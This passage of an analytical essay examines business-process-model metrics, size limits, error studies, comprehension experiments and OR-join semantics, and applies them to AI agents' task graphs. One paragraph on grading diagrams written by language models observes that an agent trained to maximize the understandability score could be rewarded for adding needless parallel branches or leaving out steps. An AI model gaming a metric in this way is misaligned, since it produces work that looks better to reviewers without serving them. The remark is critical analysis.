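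Structuredness distinguishes the two plans most clearly. With the late check, everything between the first and last task simplifies away. With the early check, the prices feed both the comparison and the budget check, so the branches do not nest, and six of the eleven nodes remain. Connector mismatch, depth and maximum connector degree are the same for both plans. Depth is 1 and maximum connector degree is 4. Connector mismatch is zero, because in a task graph with one start and one end it equals the difference between the number of splits and the number of joins, and each plan has as many splits as joins. The average connector degree is even higher for the structured plan, because the early check adds two small connectors that lower the other plan's average.

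When all the weights are 1, cross-connectivity is the share of ordered task pairs in which the second task has to wait for the first. If we count only tasks, it is 15/42 = 0.357 for the early check and 18/42 = 0.429 for the late one. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the tasks form a single chain.

### Where the numbers mislead

Density is the metric most likely to mislead, because it falls as graphs grow. Mendling compares a diagram of 18 nodes and 17 arcs with one of 8 nodes and 7 arcs. They branch in much the same way and all their connectors have three arcs, but their densities are 0.056 and 0.125. A connected graph whose paths never rejoin or loop has one arc fewer than it has nodes, so its density is 1/*N*. Across the 2,003 diagrams, the correlation between density and size was −0.659. A low density may therefore only mean that a graph is large. Arcs per node is safer for comparing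 graphs of different sizes, and Mendling's two diagrams have similar values of 0.94 and 0.88.

Many of the counts also carry almost the same information. The average diagram in Mendling's collection has 20.7 nodes and 21.1 arcs, and a diagram with more tasks usually has more events and connectors too. Before building a statistical model, Mendling dropped every count except the number of nodes because the counts were highly correlated. The number of nodes was still close to the usual limit for tolerance, the share of a metric's variation that the other metrics don't explain. If a review tool warns separately about too many nodes, arcs and connectors, the reviewer should treat these as roughly one warning.

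Tools also differ in which nodes they count. The loan request has 27 nodes in total, 19 without the intermediate events, 16 counting only tasks and connectors, and 8 counting only tasks. Events make up about half of the average diagram in the collection, so sizes measured on EPCs can't be compared directly with those of BPMN diagrams or task graphs. Removing the eight intermediate events would also change ratios. Only 3 of the remaining 21 arcs would be sequential, so sequentiality would drop from 0.345 to 0.143 even though the bank's work is the same.

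The supplier plans show that including connectors can reverse a comparison. If we count only tasks, the plan with the early check has the shorter diameter, 3 against 4, which correctly reflects that more of its work can run in parallel. If we also count connectors, it has the longer diameter, 7 against 6. The order of the two plans by density also reverses. Including connectors makes sense when comparing results with the older studies, which counted them. The version with only tasks is better for estimating how many tasks must follow one another.

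Several other choices affect the result:

- *Several starts.* Mendling leaves out work that is already parallel at the start. Ten unconnected tasks would have zero token splits, but nine once a program adds a start and an end.
- *Redundant arcs.* If "Recommend supplier" in the late plan also read the comparison directly, the additional arc would raise token splits from 2 to 3 without changing the order of the tasks.
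- *Missing connectors.* A proper split or join has at least three arcs, yet the average connector degree in Mendling's 935 diagrams from the finance industry is only 2.50. The software presumably recorded zero for diagrams without connectors, which lowers the average without describing any real connector.

### Scoring diagrams written by language models

Researchers now use these metrics to grade diagrams that language models write. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on 105 written process descriptions. Each model produced a BPMN file for each description five times, with one chance to correct an invalid file. The analysis excluded six models that produced too few valid files. Software scored the other models' diagrams on how well they followed the rules of BPMN, how similar they were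 to an expert's diagram of the same process, and how easy they should be to understand.

The understandability score is the average of 15 metrics, most of which come from Mendling. Because a node count and a ratio have different scales, Lauer and colleagues use four thresholds per metric to convert each value to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For size, the thresholds are 29.9, 43.7, 58.1 and 81.1 nodes, so the loan request would get 1 and a diagram with 45 nodes would get 0.5. A review of 109 papers by Hermann and colleagues found few concrete recommendations for what counts as a good value. Lauer and colleagues had to leave out cyclicity because they found no suitable thresholds for it.

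The eleven remaining models averaged between 0.85 and 0.90 for understandability. Lauer and colleagues also asked five experienced consultants to draw diagrams for nine other descriptions. The consultants scored 0.737 for understandability, well below Llama 3.3 70B's 0.876 on the same descriptions. They scored slightly higher than the model on similarity to the reference diagram, at 0.515 against 0.501.

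The understandability scores don't establish that the model's diagrams are easier to read, because no one tested them on readers. Lauer and colleagues also acknowledge that the score falls as diagrams grow, even when the process requires a large one. Within the Llama 3 family, the larger model scored lower for understandability than the smaller one (0.872 against 0.895), but its diagrams were closer to the reference diagrams (0.575 against 0.539). Leaving out steps can raise a diagram's understandability score while making it less similar to the reference.

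The way the score combines the metrics adds to the problem. Five of the 15 measure size: nodes, connectors, two kinds of arcs and diameter. These tend to rise together, so a large diagram loses points several times for the same property. It regains some through density, where lower values score better. Lauer and colleagues also treat more token splits and more arcs per node as improvements, whereas Mendling expected both to make errors more likely. Training an agent to maximize this score could therefore reward it for adding parallel branches, whether or not they help the reader.

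The individual metrics are more informative than the average. The models scored only around 0.5 for sequentiality and separability, and many often failed to match a split with a join. These were open models released in 2024 and 2025, with no commercial ones for comparison, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

Other evaluations rely on judgment instead of metrics. Lauer and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a language model rates diagrams from 1 to 10, and they warn that the model may miss flaws, especially in diagrams it generated. They also describe two studies in which experts assessed diagrams from BPMNGen, a system that drafts and revises diagrams in conversation. The experts found these diagrams as understandable as ones drawn by people. They judged the content to be at least comparable for smaller diagrams but worse for more complex ones, a difference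 that no metric of the graph's shape could detect.

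## Choosing a size limit

Guideline G7 is to split up a diagram with more than 50 elements. The number comes from the study of 2,003 diagrams, in which Mendling and colleagues used software to search for formal errors. The limit is therefore the size above which most diagrams contained a mistake by the person who drew them. There is much less evidence about how well other people can read a diagram of that size.

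### Where the limit of 50 comes from

All the diagrams were EPCs by practitioners, from four collections whose error rates differ widely.

| Collection | Diagrams | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| SAP Reference Model | 604 | 126 (20.9%) |
| Process redesign in the German service sector | 381 | 37 (9.7%) |
| Process documentation in the Austrian financial industry | 935 | 31 (3.3%) |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 (25.3%) |
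| All | 2,003 | 215 (10.7%) |

A diagram passed only if it was sound, meaning that every start event is usable, a run can finish from any state it reaches, and no run gets stuck before the end. One program simplified each diagram step by step and reported the errors it found. It could not fully simplify 156 diagrams, so a second program checked every state those diagrams could reach and found errors in 115 of them.

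For each size, Mendling and colleagues then calculated the share of all *larger* diagrams that had errors. This share rises with size and passes 50% at 48 nodes, which G7 apparently rounds to 50 nodes. Because the 50% figure covers all diagrams with more than 48 nodes, it is not the error rate at 48 nodes. The following invented counts show the difference.

| Nodes | Diagrams | With errors | Error rate in this row | Error rate in this row and all larger sizes |
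|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41–48 | 80 | 20 | 25% | 43% |
| 49–60 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 52% |
| More than 60 | 70 | 54 | 77% | 77% |

A company with these diagrams would also find that more than half of those above 48 nodes have errors. But only 30% of its diagrams with 49 to 60 nodes have errors, and the very large ones raise the average. If the error rate increases with size, the rate at the limit must be lower than the average rate above it. A 50-node diagram is therefore less likely to contain errors than the reason given for G7 suggests.

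The choice of 50% is also arbitrary. A company that wanted to act once a quarter of the larger diagrams were faulty would get a lower limit from the same curve. Many faulty diagrams fall under even the limit of 50 nodes, since the average faulty diagram had only 43.

Mendling and colleagues suspect that people lose track of large diagrams as they draw them. They may well be right, but larger diagrams would contain errors more often anyway, because they have more places for a mistake. If modelers got each connector wrong 2.5% of the time, whatever the diagram's size, about 10% of their diagrams with 4 connectors would contain an error, and about 26% of those with 12. Splitting a diagram would not help these modelers much, because they would still draw about the same number of connectors in total. The four collections also differ in more than size. The finance diagrams had the lowest error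 rate, but they were also the most structured and the most sequential, so some of the pattern may reflect who drew the diagrams and why.

### Fifty elements are not fifty tasks

The limit applies to the total number of tasks, events and connectors, but some of these counts predict errors better than others. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the same cumulative 50% rule to each count.

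| | Average, all diagrams | Average, correct diagrams | Average, faulty diagrams | Correlation with errors | More than half have errors above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 20.7 | 18.0 | 43.0 | 0.38 | 48 |
| Tasks | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 0.19 | 40 |
| Events | 10.5 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 0.38 | 22 |
| Connectors | 4.3 | 3.3 | 12.3 | 0.43 | 8 |
| Arcs | 21.1 | 18.1 | 45.8 | 0.38 | 62 |

Faulty diagrams had almost four times as many connectors as correct ones, but only one and a half times as many tasks. This makes sense because adding a task to a sequence cannot cause a deadlock, which requires mismatched connectors. Connector heterogeneity, or how mixed the connector types are, had the strongest correlation with faults, at 0.46.

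With the average mix of nodes, a 50-element diagram would include about 14 tasks, 25 events and 10 connectors. With the mix found in the faulty diagrams, it would include only about 10 tasks. An agent's task graph has no events and usually no visible connectors, so a limit of 50 tasks would allow several times as many tasks as the 50-element rule it is supposed to follow.

The table does give a limit of 40 for tasks alone, but it can't be very reliable. The average diagram had 6.0 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so very few can have had more than 40.

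### Predicting errors without counting nodes

Mendling and colleagues also combined the metrics in a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each metric by a coefficient, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts *s* into a probability of error, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It predicts an error if this probability is above 0.5, which means that *s* is above zero.

They first excluded 29 diagrams with incorrect syntax. Then they added metrics one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the fit. The final version has seven metrics, none of which is the number of nodes. The table shows this version applied to the loan request from "Calculating the metrics".

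| Metric | Coefficient | Loan request | Contribution to *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs per node | +4.008 | 1.074 | +4.30 |
| Connector mismatch | +0.094 | 8 | +0.75 |
| Cyclicity | +3.409 | 0.259 | +0.88 |
| Separability | −2.338 | 0.440 | −1.03 |
| Structuredness | −9.957 | 0.556 | −5.53 |
| Connector heterogeneity | +3.003 | 0.819 | +2.46 |
| Diameter | +0.064 | 14 | +0.90 |

The contributions add up to 2.73, which corresponds to a 94% probability of an error, although the diagram has only 27 nodes. This appears to be a false alarm. Neither AND split can cause a deadlock, because no AND join follows it and the OR join waits only for active branches. The score is high because the diagram is loosely structured and mixes all three connector types.

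The regression omits size because the number of nodes adds too little once the seven metrics are known. Size can still matter, since diameter and connector mismatch both tend to grow with the diagram and so carry some of the same information.

Mendling and colleagues consider structuredness the most important of the seven metrics because it has by far the largest coefficient. But a coefficient's size depends on the metric's scale, and the standard deviation across the collection is only 0.11 for structuredness, compared with 8.2 for diameter. Multiplying each coefficient by its metric's standard deviation gives 1.10 for structuredness, 1.05 for heterogeneity and between 0.27 and 0.63 for the other five. By this measure, mixing connector types matters about as much as poor structure.

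To test the regression on new diagrams, Mendling and colleagues took EPCs from four German textbooks. More than a fifth of these EPCs had errors, about twice the rate in the diagrams from practice.

| | Original diagrams | Textbook diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 1,974 | 113 |
| With errors | 213 | 25 |
| Faulty diagrams identified | 155 (72.7%) | 16 (64.0%) |
| False alarms | 37 | 2 |
| Correct predictions | 95.2% | 90.3% |
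| Correct if always predicting "no error" | 89.2% | 77.9% |

The textbook result is the fairer test, because the coefficients were fitted to the original diagrams. The result is good but uncertain, because the sample is small. Mendling and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 97% for the accuracy, and the lower end is only slightly better than always predicting "no error". They also give the number of textbook diagrams as both 112 and 113, while their counts for the four books add up to 115.

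They also report a Nagelkerke R² of 0.901, which probably overstates the fit. This statistic measures how much better a regression fits than a simple baseline. Because their regression has no constant term, the baseline normally assumes that each diagram has a 50% chance of being faulty, instead of using the actual share of faulty diagrams.

The regression doesn't apply to task graphs. When the connectors are drawn in the two plans for recommending a supplier, it gives a 53% probability of an error for the plan with the early budget check and 0.2% for the plan with the late check. But neither plan can deadlock, because both have only AND connectors and no cycles. The regression reflects which shapes tend to go with the mistakes people make when they combine several connector types by hand, and a program that derives the connectors from a list of dependencies doesn't make those mistakes.

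### Why later studies give other limits

Mendling, Sánchez-González and colleagues (2012) arrived at a lower limit in *Thresholds for error probability measures of business process models*. They studied about 2,000 diagrams using an adapted form of ROC analysis, a method for judging how well a number separates two groups. For every possible size limit, ROC analysis compares the share of faulty diagrams above the limit with the share of correct diagrams above it. Lowering the limit catches more faulty diagrams but also flags more correct ones. The best limit is the one that separates the two groups most clearly. This criterion is more sensible than the point at which half of the larger diagrams are faulty, because it accounts for both the faulty diagrams that a limit misses and the correct ones it flags.

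*Quality Assessment Strategy* by Corradini, Ferrari and colleagues (2017) lists a size threshold of 31.5 nodes. The thresholds led to a revised set of guidelines, in which G7 advises splitting up a diagram with more than 31 elements, down from 50. Mendling and colleagues checked the thresholds on 429 EPCs from an Australian financial institution.

The list has 18 thresholds, and a diagram can pass one and fail others. The loan request is below the size limit but fails at least eight of the other thresholds, including those for structuredness (0.79), arcs per node (1.021) and OR joins (0.5). The depth threshold is also 0.5, so a single AND block with a task inside exceeds it. Correct diagrams had an average depth of 0.61, so many of them must exceed it too. A modeler can use thresholds like these to decide where to look, but they would be a poor reason to reject a diagram.

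The limit of 31 is also easy to apply to the wrong count. The size figures for the 2,003 diagrams include events. If the 2012 threshold does too, a diagram of 31 elements with the average mix would have about 15 tasks and connectors, about 9 of them tasks. Corradini and colleagues' formula for the limit counts only tasks and connectors, so it would then allow diagrams about twice as large. Kopp, Orlovskyi and El Arbaouti (2022), in *A Software Solution for Quality Assessment of Business Process Models*, use the same 31.5 limit in a program that checks BPMN files, although BPMN does not require an event between one task and the next.

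The limit also depends on how an error is defined. In *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) had already examined the same 604 SAP diagrams with a more lenient test, which requires only that every element take part in at least one run that finishes properly. They chose it because modelers often draw the expected course of events and leave out exceptions. By this test, 34 diagrams (5.6%) were faulty, compared with 126 under the strict test. A cumulative curve based on the lenient test would reach 50% only at a larger size, if at all.

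In the SAP study, the number of arcs and the number of each type of node were significantly associated with errors when considered separately. When Mendling and colleagues put them into one regression, the numbers of tasks and arcs no longer had a significant effect, but each additional OR join roughly doubled the odds of an error. Splits reduced the odds by about as much as joins of the same type increased them, so adding an OR split together with an OR join changed the odds by only about 6%. In this collection, therefore, a larger diagram was not much riskier if its splits and joins came in matching pairs.

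The regression classified 95.2% of the SAP diagrams correctly, but errors were so rare that always predicting "no error" would have been right for 94.4%. It identified only 8 of the 34 faulty diagrams and raised 3 false alarms.

One of the diagrams it missed shows that the number of tasks can be a poor predictor of errors. "Certificate Creation" has only three tasks, but two parallel branches from an AND split meet at an XOR join. An XOR join is meant to receive only one active branch, so the process can't finish properly. A version of the regression with eight variables gave this diagram a 14% probability of an error. The diagram with the highest predicted probability, 94.5%, has 43 tasks, 40 events and 24 connectors, and it does contain an error.

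These studies all used EPCs. *An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* (Roy, Sajeev and colleagues, 2014) examined BPMN diagrams from projects in banking, insurance, healthcare, retail and other industries. A regression using only the number of nodes and the number of arcs per node classified 97.6% of the cases correctly. This supports the association between size and errors in today's standard notation. As in the SAP study, though, a high percentage is only meaningful when compared with the share of diagrams that had no errors. If 95% had none, for example, the regression would have been less than three percentage points more accurate than assuming that every diagram was error-free.

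Roy and colleagues also counted notation mistakes. The most common were hanging nodes and tasks with several arcs going in or out, where the modeler should have drawn a connector. In an agent's task graph, several arcs at one task are normal, so a BPMN checker would report an error at nearly every point where a correct graph branches or rejoins.

### How size affects readers

Direct evidence on readers is much more limited. Only two of the three studies of size in Figl's review found lower scores for larger diagrams, and the 73-student experiment did not vary the number of tasks.

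The most specific figures come from Sánchez-González, García and colleagues (2010), in *Quality Assessment of Business Process Models Based on Thresholds*. They used a series of experiments that recorded how long people took, how many questions they answered correctly, and their efficiency, which combines the two. They derived metric values for four levels of efficiency from the relationship between these results and the metrics. Corradini and colleagues list the values for understanding a diagram, some of which are shown here.

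| | Very efficient | Rather efficient | Rather inefficient | Very inefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 31 | 37 | 50 | 65 |
| Arcs between nodes | 20 | 34 | 49 | 72 |
| Events | 2 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Connectors | 0 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Arcs per node | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

In the first row, people read very efficiently at 31 nodes and are already rather inefficient at 50. These values match both limits from the error studies, but partly by coincidence, because the two kinds of study count different things. Corradini and colleagues count only tasks and connectors as nodes in this table and list events separately. A diagram with 31 tasks and connectors is about twice as large as an EPC with 31 elements.

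The columns also can't be read as descriptions of a good or bad diagram. Connecting 31 nodes takes at least 30 arcs, but the first column has 20. A ratio of 0.4 arcs per node is impossible in any connected diagram with more than one node. BPMN diagrams can have separate parts for different participants, but 31 nodes with 20 arcs would form at least 11 parts. The values were presumably estimated separately for each metric, and some seem to lie outside the range of ordinary diagrams.

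Such labels are unstable. In a later set of connector thresholds, also by Sánchez-González and colleagues and reported by Corradini and colleagues, a diagram with 10 to 12 connectors is "easy to understand", and one with 13 to 18 is moderately difficult. In the earlier table, 10 connectors already make reading rather inefficient. Some of the difference may come from how the thresholds were calculated. *A study of the effectiveness of two threshold definition techniques* (Sánchez-González, García and colleagues, 2012) compared ROC analysis with the Bender method and found ROC analysis more accurate. The Bender method uses a regression to find the value at which the risk reaches a level chosen in advance, so the limit depends on how much risk the person choosing that level accepts.

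None of this shows a size at which comprehension drops sharply. The four levels divide a gradual decline into steps, and 48 nodes is simply where the cumulative error curve crosses 50%. Cognitive load theory also gives little reason to expect a sharp limit, since the load depends on the question. Once a reader has found two neighboring tasks, they can check their order as well in a graph of 200 tasks as in one of 20. But to check whether anything uses an outdated price, they must follow every path from that price, and the number of paths can grow much faster than the number of tasks.

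For an agent's task graph, the values from readers are a better starting point than the limits from the error studies because they at least concern reading. They include connectors, which a task graph leaves out, so the equivalent number of tasks depends on how much the graph branches. The supplier plan with the early budget check has 7 tasks and 4 implied connectors, and a graph with the same proportions would reach 31 nodes at about 20 tasks. With the proportions of the late-check plan it would take about 24 tasks, and a simple chain would take 31. Reading probably becomes slower and less accurate well before 50 tasks in a graph that branches as much as these plans, but the experiments behind these values used BPMN diagrams and did not test whether people notice that a plan is wrong.

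## Choosing connectors and limiting branches

Two diagrams with the same number of tasks can branch very differently. In *What Makes Process Models Understandable?*, Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso (2007) kept the number of tasks constant to find out which other properties matter to readers. The seven guidelines cite this 73-student experiment for size, routing paths and structure.

### Twelve diagrams with 25 tasks each

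Students from three universities read 12 diagrams of 25 tasks each and answered eight closed questions and one open question about each diagram. The researchers obtained 847 of the 876 evaluations they would have had if everyone had finished.

For the metrics, the sample size is only 12. Each metric has one value per diagram, so the researchers compared 12 values with 12 average scores. Only density and average connector degree correlated significantly with the scores. The intervals in the table come from the standard formula for 12 data points.

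| Metric | Correlation with average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average connector degree | −0.674 | −0.90 to −0.16 |
| Density | −0.618 | −0.88 to −0.07 |
| Number of OR joins | −0.330 | −0.76 to +0.30 |

The first interval ranges from a very strong relationship to a weak one. The last one includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish whether OR joins make diagrams harder to understand. Structuredness didn't have the expected sign, although the seven guidelines cite this experiment in support of nesting.

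The two significant metrics, density and average connector degree, partly measure the same thing. Splitting a busy connector into two smaller ones adds one node and one arc. In a diagram with 40 nodes and 45 arcs, this lowers density from 0.0288 to 0.0280 and also lowers average connector degree. Density is less misleading here than usual because diagrams with equal numbers of tasks don't differ much in size. Even so, the experiment supports one rule about busy connectors, not two.

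Reijers and Mendling's longer analysis, *A Study into the Factors that Influence the Understandability of Business Process Models* (2011), considers readers and diagrams together. They found that both affect understanding, but that differences between readers seem to matter more. They also repeated the study with professional modelers. Neither this analysis nor the 2007 paper found a significant relationship between the depth of nested blocks in a diagram and how well people understand it.

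### The loop that readers missed

The researchers made diagram L, one of the 12, by changing a single connector in another diagram to XOR. Its average score was 5.5, while the others averaged between 6.8 and 7.4. Readers had missed a path through a loop. They apparently saw an exclusive choice and concluded that tasks on different branches could never both run, although the loop let the process return and take another branch. Readers could make the same mistake about Correct and Pay in the expense diagram.

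Changing a connector's type doesn't change its number of arcs, so Diagram L had the same density and average connector degree as the diagram it came from. Neither metric can account for its much lower score.

This also makes the correlations in the table less reliable. The other averages lie within 0.6 points of one another, so the gap between L and the rest accounts for at least two thirds of the variation in average scores. Any metric on which L scores high will therefore look harmful, whatever caused the misreading. The result for connector degree is more believable because several other studies in Figl's review support it, but a correlation of −0.674 probably makes the effect look more certain than it is.

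Figl and Laue note that they observed nearly the same thing with their own question about an XOR block inside a loop, which 76% of students got wrong. It was one of 16 questions about exclusiveness. Without it, the average score for these questions would rise from 70% to about 73%, still below the averages for order and concurrency. Scores also varied far more within this group than within the others, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points compared with 6 to 11, so some questions about exclusive choices are easy while most students get others wrong.

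### Asking reviewers whether they understood

Students in the 2007 experiment also rated how difficult the diagrams were. Their ratings correlated only weakly with their scores (r = 0.234), accounting for about 5% of the variation. When someone approves an agent's plan and says it was easy to follow, that comment is very weak evidence that they read it correctly.

A question with a checkable answer would provide better evidence. For example, a program could ask a reviewer, before they approve the expense process, whether the office can still pay a claim after sending it back for correction. The program can compute the answer from the graph, so nobody has to write an answer key. Questions about loops would be especially useful because readers can miss a loop without noticing any difficulty.

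### Loops, choices and parallel work

In their first analysis, Figl and Laue grouped questions by whether they concerned order, concurrency, exclusiveness or repetition. The difference in correct answers between the groups just missed significance (p = 0.058), so the data only suggest that people judge order and concurrency more accurately than repetition and exclusiveness. Perceived difficulty did differ significantly, with repetition rated hardest and order easiest.

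The drawback of this grouping is that a question's wording doesn't determine what a reader has to understand. For example, asking whether two tasks can run at the same time in the diagram of the response to polluted drinking water sounds like a question about parallel work. But if one task comes directly after the other, the reader only has to follow a sequence.

Figl and Laue (2015), in *Influence Factors for Local Comprehensibility of Process Models*, therefore regrouped the questions by the structure a reader must understand to answer them. They appear to have used the same 199 students, so this is a better analysis of the first experiment rather than a second experiment. They dropped three of the 64 questions because students who did well overall did not do better on them. They also compared students who answered at most four questions correctly on an eight-question test of modeling knowledge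 with those who answered at least six correctly, and left out those with exactly five.

In the table, ease is the average rating on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

| Structure the reader must understand | Correct, less knowledge | Correct, more knowledge | Ease, less knowledge | Ease, more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 81% | 87% | 4.57 | 5.22 |
| XOR | 75% | 82% | 4.64 | 5.12 |
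| AND | 72% | 82% | 4.52 | 5.00 |
| Loop | 54% | 78% | 3.96 | 4.80 |
| A combination of XOR, AND or loop | 63% | 74% | 3.83 | 4.65 |

Students with less knowledge had particular trouble with loops. They got barely more than half of the loop questions right, and rated them 3.96, almost exactly the middle of the scale ("neither difficult nor easy"). They scored 24 percentage points below the more knowledgeable students on loops, compared with 6 to 11 points below on everything else. Figl and Laue suggest that more advanced modelers have already learned to recognize a loop as a unit. If so, loops are reasonable to show to process specialists but risky to show to a manager who rarely reads diagrams.

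The evidence about loops is limited. None of the 16 questions about the drinking-water diagram depends on a loop alone, so the loop category probably contains few questions. Figl and Laue also compared all five categories in pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons. Only the differences between loops and sequences (about 18 points) and between combinations and sequences (about 15 points) would remain significant after a correction. The 12-point difference between loops and simple XOR choices was only borderline significant even without a correction.

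There was no meaningful difference between XOR and AND. Earlier work had disagreed about which is harder. According to Figl and Laue, Sánchez-González and colleagues concluded that XOR is harder, while a study of practitioners by Weitlaner and colleagues found slightly lower scores for concurrency. In the original weights behind the cognitive weights metric, parallel work is the hardest at 4, compared with 3 for a loop and 2 for a choice, but those weights had no experimental basis. Figl and Laue think parallel work may be harder to follow in program code than in a diagram.

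A loop and a simple choice both consist of an XOR split and an XOR join, so a metric that counts XOR connectors gives them the same difficulty score. Figl and Laue recommend counting loops separately from choices, and a program that checks agents' graphs can do this easily by looking for cycles.

### Difficulty depends on which tasks the reader compares

A metric such as average connector degree gives one number for a whole diagram, but readers rarely need the whole diagram to answer a question. Figl and Laue therefore used the distance between two tasks (see "Cognitive load"). They arranged the diagram as a tree, in which each block is a branch that holds the tasks and smaller blocks inside it, then counted the steps from one task to the other and subtracted one.

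In the expense diagram, Receipts and Budget share the AND block, so their distance is 1. Register is outside the loop and Receipts is two blocks further in, so the path between them in the tree has four steps and their distance is 3.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, less knowledge | 84% | 73% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 72% | 71% |
| Correct, more knowledge | 91% | 84% | 83% | 80% | 71% | 75% | 87% |

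In both groups, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points or more between distance 1 and distance 5. It rose again beyond 5, but very few questions covered those distances. Of all the properties tested, distance had the clearest relationship with the scores. The effect of distance may also explain why the earlier experiments found no effect of nesting. A deeply nested diagram is only harder if the question requires the reader to look across its levels, and many questions don't.

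Distance can also underestimate difficulty. Correct and Pay have a distance of 1 because they are in the same block, but a reader who looks only at that block will misread their relationship. The same is true of Figl and Laue's XOR block inside a loop. A tool that uses distance to predict misreadings should therefore also flag any pair of tasks that share a loop.

Figl and Laue also tested whether a cut vertex between two tasks helps readers, since one task then clearly comes before it and the other after. Students answered 79.9% of the questions about such pairs correctly and 75.8% of the others, but the difference was not significant. A similar experiment by Mendling and Strembeck did find that diagrams with more cut vertices are easier to understand.

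Students were also better at rejecting false statements than at confirming true ones, by 7 to 8 percentage points, although Figl and Laue had expected the opposite. They suggest this is because one counterexample is enough to reject a statement, whereas confirming it requires ruling out every counterexample. That explanation fits statements such as "A runs before B", but it doesn't fit the half of their question wordings that said something *can* happen, because a single permitted run confirms such a statement.

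Measuring difficulty locally helps a reviewer because a program can then point to particular places in the graph. If the main risk in a plan is a payment without a budget check, the distance between the payment and the check matters more than the average for the whole graph. Figl and Laue propose that diagram editors highlight the parts likely to be misread, instead of only warning that the diagram is complex.

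### Why OR joins are hard

A reader can tell what an XOR or AND join will do by looking at the join alone. An OR join must wait for every *active* branch, and a decision in a distant part of the diagram may determine whether a branch is active. Van der Aalst, Desel and Kindler call this property non-locality in *On the semantics of EPCs*. The small office example below illustrates it with two rows that start independently.

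```
Prepare payment list ───────────────────→ OR → Send payments

↑
Review dispute → XOR ─┬→ Add payment ─────┘
                      └→ Reject dispute → end
```

Suppose the payment list is ready while a colleague is still reviewing the dispute. The OR join has to hold the list because another payment may arrive. If the colleague rejects the dispute, no other payment can arrive, so the join releases the list even though nothing has changed at the join itself. An XOR join would release the list at once, and the office might then run "Send payments" twice. An AND join would hold the list forever if the colleague rejected the dispute.

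Loops make this worse. Dumas, Grosskopf and colleagues give an example in *Semantics of Standard Process Models with OR-joins*. Two specification tasks run in parallel in the first round, but only one runs again in later rounds. The join after them must wait for both tasks the first time and only one after that, so the reader has to remember which round the process is in to know what the join will do.

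In some diagrams, the rule for OR joins has no consistent meaning. For example, two OR joins may each have one incoming branch from the other, and work may have already arrived on each join's remaining branch. If both joins wait, nothing more can arrive, so under the rule they should proceed. But if both proceed, each will receive work from the other, so they should have waited. Van der Aalst and his coauthors call this a vicious circle and conclude that no formal definition can fully match the informal meaning of EPCs.

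BPMN has a similar problem. In the specification that Dumas and colleagues examined, an OR join waits for work produced "upstream", but they point out that the word isn't defined and that its meaning is unclear in a diagram with cycles. They propose a rule that lets both joins in a vicious circle proceed and doesn't require examining every state the process could reach, as an earlier definition did. Other definitions exist, and PROS Lab's *Global vs. Local OR-Join Semantics* (2021) warns that processes may behave differently from one BPMN tool to another. A reviewer's reasonable reading of an OR join may therefore not match what the software does.

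There is much less evidence on how often people misread OR joins. The correlation in the 2007 experiment was not significant, and Figl and Laue left OR connectors out of their study because they considered them of little practical relevance. They do cite research in which people tended to understand the word "or" as exclusive.

Nagy (2013), in *The influence of process contructs on process model understandability*, tested OR directly. Thirty students saw four small BPMN diagrams and had 60 seconds to answer five questions about each. The estimated difficulty was 2.14 for OR, 1.44 for AND and 0.72 for XOR, but none was significant at the 5% level. The design can't establish this order, though it looks plausible. Four average scores have only three independent differences, and three estimates can always be chosen to reproduce them. Three of the diagrams averaged between 3.10 and 3.17 out of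 5 and the fourth averaged 3.67, so the estimates mostly reflect the fourth diagram, or its questions, being easier.

### How workflow software avoids the problem

Companies that sold software for running processes had to make OR joins work. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe several products that did this by restricting what people could draw.

FileNET's eProcess required every AND or OR split to have a matching join. If a split activates three branches, for example, it sets a counter to three. Each branch that reaches the join lowers the counter by one. The process continues when the counter reaches zero, so the join can be executed without checking the rest of the diagram.

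IBM's MQSeries Workflow didn't require matching pairs, but it prohibited cycles. Every arc starts out as "unevaluated". It becomes true when the task before it runs, and false once that task is certain not to run. A task waits until all its incoming arcs have been evaluated. In a technique called dead-path elimination, each task on a skipped branch passes the value false to the next, so the join always receives a value from that branch.

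TIBCO's InConcert went further and prohibited cycles and XOR splits. People could instead attach a condition to a task, and the software skipped the task if the condition was false. Every join then worked as an AND join. TIBCO chose this simple language because users could change a process while it was running, and the company wanted to make deadlocks impossible.

An agent's task graph usually has no cycles, so the last two solutions suit it well. Suppose in the plan for recommending a supplier, the agent should get reviews only for suppliers it has not used before. Instead of adding an OR split, it can keep the graph as it is and label the task "Get reviews (new suppliers only)". If the condition is false, the task counts as finished without doing anything, and "Compare offers" starts when the prices and delivery times are ready. A reader can still assume that every task starts only after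 all the tasks pointing to it have finished.

This also reduces the number of connectors. Replacing an OR pair with five optional branches would otherwise take 12 connectors, but two AND connectors are enough if each task carries its own condition. The reader has to read the conditions, and none of these experiments tested whether people find them easier than connectors. Conditions on separate tasks also don't show that two tasks exclude each other, so an XOR split is clearer for a choice between paying and rejecting a claim.

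### How many branches to draw

The experiments support keeping connectors small, but they don't establish a maximum number of branches, so any specific limit is a matter of judgment. Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso correlated scores with the average connector size across a whole diagram, and none of the experiments here compared one wide split with two narrower ones in the same process. It seems reasonable to accept splits with two or three branches and to check whether wider ones combine things that should be separate.

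Dividing an XOR connector often produces connectors that correspond to something a reader can name. Earlier examples are the expense office's three-way split and the six-arc connector that Mendling and colleagues divided in the complaint process.

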